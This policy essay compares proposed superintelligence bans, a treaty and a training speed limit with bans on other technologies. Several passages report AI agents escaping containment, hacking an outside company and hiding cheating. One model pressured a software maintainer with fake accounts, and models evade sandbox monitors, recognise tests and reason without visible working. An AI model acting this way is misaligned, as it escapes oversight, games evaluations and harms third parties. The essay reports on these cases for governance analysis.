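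The speed limit might be a waiting period. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models until the period ended. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would limit a company to at most four rounds a year of using one model to improve the next, however fast the models worked, and a 60-day wait would limit it to six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26 rounds, although Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

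The time needed to design and train a model currently limits the pace more than any of these numbers. The wait would still have some effect, because engineers would have to keep using an older model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the extra time helped it fix more than 18,000 security problems.

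Unlike a moratorium that lasts until a condition is met, a waiting period lets the company proceed on day 91 whether or not anyone has learned that the model is safe. It therefore depends on the testing and blocking powers in the second part of the plan. It also needs a definition of "significantly greater", or a company could release many small improvements and never have to wait. The embedded evaluators would help enforce the waiting period, since an outsider cannot see which model an engineer is using.

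Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the positions on state laws and lawsuits but rejects the assumption behind the plan, which is Amodei's belief that careful companies can make the risks very small if they have enough time (in the first section's terms, that m can come close to 1). Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, leaving aside economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, better inspections and a 90-day wait would only delay the dangerous model somewhat.

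David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attacked the plan as "regulatory capture", in which a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that testing and evaluation are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million.

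Congress could largely solve this by covering only the biggest developers, as California does with its $500 million revenue test, and Amodei's proposals concern frontier models. But safety advocates have long warned that people can download smaller models and customise them until few safeguards remain, so exempting more small developers may let more of the harm continue. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to read his definitions closely, but it does not show that the testing is unnecessary.

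Other companies took similar positions on the day Amodei published his plan. OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before reaching each new level of intelligence, which would turn the thresholds in company frameworks into a shared rule. Amodei still regards a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, so his plan is much less restrictive than the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September.

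By early December Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and say that AI is a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and they would need Republican votes to override a veto.

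## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once there was "strong public buy-in". The tens of thousands of signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon.

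The proposed prohibition is a moratorium because it has conditions for ending, but it is a demanding one. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or whether public buy-in means a vote, a poll or something else. Scientists might also need evidence from systems close to superintelligence before they could agree. Researchers face the same difficulty with mirror bacteria.

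A month earlier, more than 200 public figures and 70 organisations had issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and on ways to enforce them. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without permission. Under such limits, a company could still build an extremely capable model as long as neither the model nor its users did anything forbidden. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

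### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from the first announcement, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The earlier wording would have banned a system that only matched people at many tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

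The ban on superintelligence is permanent. The bill also bans systems that have any of six "precursor" traits, which it describes as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

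- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

It would be illegal for anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even if a company used it only internally.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no end date, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. The department could also end it quickly by writing weak rules. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would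 have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release.

The department would monitor advanced systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department on international agreements. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

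As Reason points out, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, an engineer could risk prosecution by starting an ordinary large training run. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests that a company could fix a model instead of destroying it, but a criminal law should state clearly what someone who discovers a banned trait must do.

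### The draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that could delay superintelligence for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous.

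The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council. Members would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. By the rule of six operations per parameter per word fragment, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion fragments takes 6 × 10^23 operations, so a developer could get approval for it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so training it would have been prohibited.

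Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored owner could hardly exceed the upper limit alone. But the same 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days, and a hundred owners who pooled their chips could in theory reach 10^24 in the same time, though slow connections between them would delay the work.

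The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as good as one that now takes about 2.3 × 10^25. The coalition would forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or that could defeat its monitoring. It would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

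The proposed research ban is harsher than the American funding ban on gain-of-function research, which leaves private work legal. A chip limit mostly affects companies with large data centres, while a research ban could stop someone with a laptop from publishing an idea. American courts might also object, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitutional right to free speech protects computer source code.

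Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and the equipment to make them, economic sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions and money, but it did not provide for disrupting another country's factories. Such disruption could itself start a conflict, especially with a nuclear power.

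### What the law would define

A ban can define a dangerous AI system by the outcome it could cause, by what it can do, or by inputs such as the computation used to train it. The two drafts contain all three kinds of definition. The table applies them to Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026.

| Basis | Test | Result for Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Could it disempower humanity? (bill) | Probably not, but no experiment can settle it |
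| Capability | Does it beat humans in most domains? (bill) | Depends on which humans |
| Capability | Does it have a precursor trait? (bill) | Almost certainly yes, so illegal |
| Inputs | Did training take at least 10^25 operations? (bill) | Almost certainly yes, so further development would stop |
| Inputs | Did training take more than 10^24 operations? (treaty) | Almost certainly yes, so no new model of this size |

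Lawyers object to outcome definitions because a regulator cannot apply them until it is too late. No one can let a model try to overthrow humanity in order to test whether it is able to. A developer who sincerely believes that a model is harmless will go ahead, and a prosecutor could prove the model dangerous only with disputed predictions. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by measuring materials. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as an amount that might be enough for a bomb, whatever its owner intends.

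Whether a model exceeds "human" performance depends on which humans it is compared with. Claude Fable 5.2 probably beats an average adult at most written tasks. It is arguable whether it beats the best specialist in each field, and the answer may change with the next release. Legislators could specify a comparison group and a list of tests in a statute, but developers would then have a reason to make their models fail the tests.

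Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the precursor traits would make today's AI illegal. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors, who say in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. METR's estimate that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic also supports the argument. The trait of deceiving humans is even broader, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, deceived other players, though nobody thinks it was close to superintelligence.

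Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he may want to ban some models that companies already sell. But a law presented as a ban on superintelligence should not accidentally ban a board-game program. Congress could require a trait to reach a stated level, such as enabling a novice to make a weapon that existing tools could not help them make. It could also require several traits at once. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a federal testing programme instead of a ban. It describes superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape control, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

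Computation is the easiest of the three to measure. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude Fable 5.2, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and leading companies have greatly increased their training since. A compute limit is imprecise, however, because it applies regardless of what a model is for. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, just over the treaty's limit, so the treaty would have prohibited it unless the coalition made an exception. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. It is even less precise, since banks and film studios use data centres too.

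A compute limit may also fail to block the most dangerous route to superintelligence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how automated researchers could improve AI quickly through better software, without waiting for more chips. The treaty therefore needs its research restrictions as well, however intrusive they are.

Lawmakers could use computation to decide which developers must undergo testing, and measured capabilities to decide which models to forbid. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, since it uses lists of chemicals to guide inspectors and a separate rule to define what counts as a weapon. This approach would not help with a model that hides its capabilities.

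### Systems that nobody can test safely

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argued that a government should not license an AI system that nobody can test safely. They were writing about agents trained to maximise rewards over long periods. Such an agent could get more reward by taking control of the process that supplies it, and people who might switch it off would be an obstacle.

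A laboratory test of such an agent is dangerous if it gives the agent a real chance to escape human control, and good behaviour in a test without that chance shows little about what the agent would do if it had one. A capable agent may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them.

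Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. The exercise revealed the bad behaviour, which suggests that tests have some value. But it did so only after the agents had attacked an outside company, and a much more capable system might do irreparable damage.

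Cohen and colleagues argue, in the first section's terms, that nobody can measure m for these systems. That is a good reason to refuse a licence, but a regulator can do that without a ban. A ban adds protection if officials would accept weak tests under commercial pressure, or if the danger begins in the laboratory but the licence covers only release. MIRI raises the second problem in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, where MIRI welcomes the bill but regrets that it would not require companies to disclose models before training or internal use. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection because it would let the government block training.

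The argument also gives less support to a permanent ban than to a moratorium, because researchers may learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings, or to build useful systems that do not pursue long-term rewards. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the psychologist Marcus (2026) opposes the bill's permanent ban but accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary.

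### If rivals continue

Marcus also objects that the American ban would be unilateral. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Scher and colleagues agree that one country cannot achieve much alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

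How much this matters depends on whether the winner could control the superintelligence it built. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country values winning the race at 100, losing it at −50 and a world where everyone stops at 0. If superintelligence escapes control, everyone gets −1,000. With a 10% chance of escape, building it while the rival stops is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the country does better by stopping too. If the chance of escape is below about 9%, building is better.

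If the rival builds superintelligence, staying out is worth 0.9 × −50 − 100 = −145, while joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 0.9 × 25 − 100 = −77.5. So each country should stop if it trusts the other to stop, and otherwise race. A treaty with good monitoring could create that trust, unlike a ban in one country. But if racing makes both sides careless and doubles the risk to 20%, joining is worth −180, which is worse than staying out even if the rival continues.

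The 10% is close to the figure used by Scher and colleagues, who write that many experts think there is about a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues consider this unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put it lower. Such estimates are largely guesswork and can justify either decision in this example, so confident claims that a country must race or must stop deserve suspicion.

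### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A superintelligence that people could control might cure diseases much sooner than human scientists would. If so, people would die during each year of delay who could have been saved, and a permanent ban would give up these benefits altogether. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty would give up useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

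Supporters reply that narrower AI can supply many of the same benefits. Casar has said that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win its developers a Nobel Prize, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, according to Epoch AI's estimate, few enough that the treaty would not require approval. But other narrow models may need large amounts of computation, as ESM3 did. The bill would also ban some models that scientists already use, so it would take away benefits long before anyone was close to building superintelligence.

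A pause could also protect established companies. If they could keep selling their existing large models while newcomers could not train competing ones, the pause would work like a patent. The bill's precursor rules would limit this advantage by making many of those existing models illegal too. The charter system that would follow the pause is a bigger concern, because Sacks's objection about fixed costs and regulatory capture also applies to it.

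The risk that governments would abuse their powers is harder to dismiss. Officials who can inspect data centres, question researchers and forbid publications could use those powers against critics. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier. A government that controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than one that inspected data centres. Still, the draft would give two governments control over a worldwide system, so other countries would have good reason to demand seats on the council and a right of appeal.

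### Public opinion and the prospects in Congress

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a moratorium and people who want a permanent ban, so it does not show majority support for the Sanders and Casar bill.

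In a Gallup survey earlier that year, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Both surveys are more than a year old, and neither asked people to weigh a ban against specific losses, such as slower medical research.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request falls far short of a ban, though a ban would need many of the same tools. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some employees later endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind.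 Scholz, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

The bill has little chance of becoming law in its present form. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities may be more receptive, but Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Forkast reported that in September all G20 members, including the United States, endorsed principles that advise against new regulators just for AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, said it wanted a more measured approach.

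A narrower ban has better prospects. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna has proposed prohibiting self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would leave most uses of current models legal, but its drafters would still have to define self-improvement. The September bill uses the term once without defining it. AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories, so the definition would have to state how much of the work people must still do.

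## How frontier AI capabilities compare with technologies that were banned

The superintelligence bans describe a system that nobody has built. Legislators can learn more from abilities that current models have to some degree, because researchers can test them. Four of these abilities worry regulators most: helping people make biological weapons, attacking computers, automating AI research, and acting against human oversight. The eight questions from the first section have different answers for each ability, so a legislature could sensibly ban one and license another.

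### Help with biological weapons

Companies measure this ability partly with uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. In October 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in such trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reprints the statement. Amodei was defending his company's record and gave no figures in the statement.

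The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had reported related findings in December 2025. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, models knew more about biology and chemistry than people with doctorates in those fields. They could also write accurate protocols for complex scientific tasks and help users when an experiment went wrong. These findings do not show that a novice could build a weapon, which would also require materials, equipment and practical skill.

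The same knowledge is valuable to drug designers, who need to design new proteins that stick to a chosen target. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of this skill, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the score is evidence of benefit at least as much as of danger.

There is a strong case for banning AI models from helping people make biological weapons. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo its release. Few customers need a model's help with dangerous pathogens, and a company could check the credentials of those who do. Nearly every government already condemns biological weapons. But the same research can often serve a vaccine or a weapon, depending on the user's purpose, and many laboratories now rely on models for ordinary biology. A company can monitor its own servers for suspicious requests, but it cannot see what people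 do with a model they have downloaded.

The closest case is the US funding ban of July 2026 on dangerous gain-of-function research, which also tries to stop work that could cause an epidemic without stopping the study of disease. But that research is easier to control, because risky experiments happen in laboratories that usually depend on grants, whereas anyone with an account can ask a model a question.

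### Cyberattack

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the CyScenarioBench test, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On a test of finding software flaws already listed in a public catalogue, the score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%. Anthropic reported these figures for its own product, but independent tests show the same trend. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up.

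Victims of a cyberattack can often repair the damage by restoring their files and fixing the flaw, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people. Defenders need the same ability as attackers, because both start by finding the flaw, so Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A ban would take the tool from them while criminals and foreign governments looked for another one. Programmers already depend on models that write and check code. People who oppose hacking object to the attack, which is a crime in most countries, and hardly ever to the skill.

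Phosgene, which is legal in industry but banned as a weapon, is the closest parallel to frontier AI capabilities. But an inspector can compare a factory's phosgene stock with its output. An AI search for software flaws leaves no stockpile to measure, and it looks much the same whether the user means to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Automation of AI research

AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. One complaint about Anthropic, from a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, is that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model 62.8%, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A score of 62.8% does not mean the model can do 62.8% of the job, because the parts it can't do may be the hardest.

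The evaluator METR has studied automated AI research more closely than any other outsider. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

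Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is fair, but the redactions are a problem for any law that depends on public evidence.

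Automated AI research would cause harm indirectly, by leaving less time to make each model safe, and nobody can put a defensible number on that harm. A company could stop using an automated researcher, but the algorithms it had found would still be known. Human researchers could do the same work, but more slowly. It is hard to say where automated research begins, because there are many small steps between a tool that completes a line of code and a system that runs a whole project.

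Mirror bacteria resemble this case in that only a few groups could take the dangerous step, the preparatory work is useful, and the most informative test might cause the harm. But people would give up less by banning mirror bacteria, which have no commercial use yet, whereas the leading AI companies use automated research every day and compete on the results.

### Acting against human oversight

An AI agent acts against oversight when it hides what it is doing, gets around its restrictions or resists correction. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face did some of these things. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its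 cyber safeguards were switched off, so the test does not show how it behaves for ordinary customers.

No customer wants a model to evade oversight, so a ban that removed only this behaviour would sacrifice no benefits. But nobody builds the behaviour on purpose. It draws on planning, programming and persuasion, which developers want for other reasons, so a ban modelled on the laser protocol, covering models "specifically designed" to evade oversight, would probably ban nothing. A law can clearly forbid an operator to let an agent disable a monitor, but banning the ability to do so would come close to banning capable agents.

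Landmines are the banned technology most similar to an AI agent that evades oversight, since a mine also stays active after its owner stops watching. But an army that lays a mine intends it to explode without further orders, and the mine does nothing else. The agent does something its operator did not intend, and the operator may not know what it will do next.

### One model sold as two products

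In 1995 diplomats could tell a blinding laser from a rangefinder because they were usually separate devices built for different jobs. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When these flag a question, a weaker model usually answers it instead, by default Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Security teams and life scientists whose work is hindered by the safeguards can apply to verification programmes for fuller access, including to Mythos.

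If Congress banned "AI capable of serious cyberattacks" and the ban covered any model with that ability, Fable and Mythos would both be illegal, because the ability is in the weights they share. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday coding, scored 81.3% on the flaw-finding test with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, so a limit set at its level would also ban Opus 5.5.

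Congress could instead forbid companies to supply the ability to unvetted users. Fable would then be legal as long as its safeguards worked, and Mythos would be legal for approved users. This would combine a ban with a permit-and-mitigate regime, much like the EU's rules on live facial recognition. Or Congress could forbid only the attacks themselves, which existing criminal law already does.

The middle course looks the most workable because it keeps nearly all the benefit. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos scored 75.3%. But the rerouting happens on servers, not inside the model, so someone who stole a copy of Fable could use its abilities without that protection. A company that supplies Fable therefore has to guard it as closely as Mythos.

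Filters also separate harmful requests from harmless ones imprecisely. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and the filter catches 95 of them while flagging 4% of all sessions. Of the 40,000 flagged sessions, only about one in 420 is malicious. A company can tolerate this because rerouting an innocent user to a weaker model is a small harm, but a police force or prosecutor could not tolerate such an error rate.

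Judgments about which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release can also change quickly. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards, then released a public version less than three months later. In effect, the company imposed a moratorium on itself and lifted it once it was satisfied with new safeguards. Better filters may have justified the release, or commercial pressure may have made the filters look good enough, and an outsider would need test results to know which.

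### Whether safeguards can be shown to work

Safeguards against misuse by people are easier to test than safeguards against a model that acts on its own. For misuse, a company can pay skilled people to seek dangerous answers from the model and count how often they succeed, which gives at least a rough value for m, the share of harm that safeguards remove. A model that acts on its own is harder to test because it may behave differently when it detects a test.

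Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to address this problem in steps. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, and that a severe unknown fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and blocking would probably prevent catastrophe from most of the remaining faults. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

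In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

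In the first section's terms, the reviewers thought h was still small, and they had little confidence in m. This low-risk finding supports permitting the July models but provides almost no evidence about their successors. The review was also "relatively lightweight". METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

AISI's December findings cover one safeguard, monitoring, in more detail. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and raises an alarm or blocks the agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

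One of those properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. A monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

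AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). Refusal prevented more escapes than the monitor did. This is a difficulty for a regulator because refusal depends on the model's own dispositions, which the monitor is meant to check.

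The conditions favoured escape because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and it says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI's researchers expect the same trend from different evidence. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and that later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes.

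In 96% of AISI's test runs before one of its releases, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is the biggest difference from the recombinant DNA experiments. Being observed did not change how the weakened gut bacterium behaved, so when it died in volunteers, researchers could expect it to die in other people too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model that scores well on a safety test may have learned only to pass such tests. She worries that talk of auditing is premature when companies make so few claims an auditor could check.

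Testing can itself be dangerous. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, and could resume most of its work. It is mildly encouraging that a government institute could make its tests safer within weeks, but a more capable agent would need stronger containment.

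### Whether anyone could detect a violation

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures that a worldwide halt might need and rates how ready the technology is. "High" means there is no technical obstacle, and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. All three authors work at MIRI, which wants such a halt, so their low ratings carry more weight than their high ones.

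| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips through manufacturers | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Protect whistleblowers | High |
| Restrict the release of open models | High |
| Secure model weights against theft | Medium |
| Ban particular lines of research | Medium |
| Build chips that report their own location | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |
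| Make models that nobody can retrain for new dangers | Low |

A government could detect a very large training run fairly well, because the run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Once a dangerous model exists, a regulator also has to control who runs it, which is harder to detect because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training. Automated research inside a company would be harder still to detect from outside, so a regulator would depend on embedded evaluators and on employees willing to talk.

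Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Experts had expected rich countries to keep a lead of up to 20 or 30 years in blinding lasers. The readiness rating for restricting open release is high because a developer can decline to publish a model, but nobody can recover the copies after publication.

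The computation needed to train a model with a given ability also keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that it halves every eight months. Suppose a banned ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. At that rate, the requirement would fall to 10^24 operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, after about 6.6 halvings, or roughly four and a half years. The treaty would also let anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored, which can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. After about six years, that would be enough to train a model with the banned ability.

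The trend may slow, and the treaty's research ban is meant to slow it. Without such a ban, a compute limit would work for a few years and then have to be lowered repeatedly until it covered ordinary computers. Monitoring such computers is among the measures that are least ready for use.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Proposals to track AI chips borrow openly from nuclear inspections. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track them. Training frontier AI needs advanced chips, which only a few factories can produce. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare nuclear and AI governance and found that they often focused on chips, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

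A ban and a permit can work side by side, as they do in the nuclear system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries may run reactors under inspection but may not build bombs. Many people want a similar division for AI.

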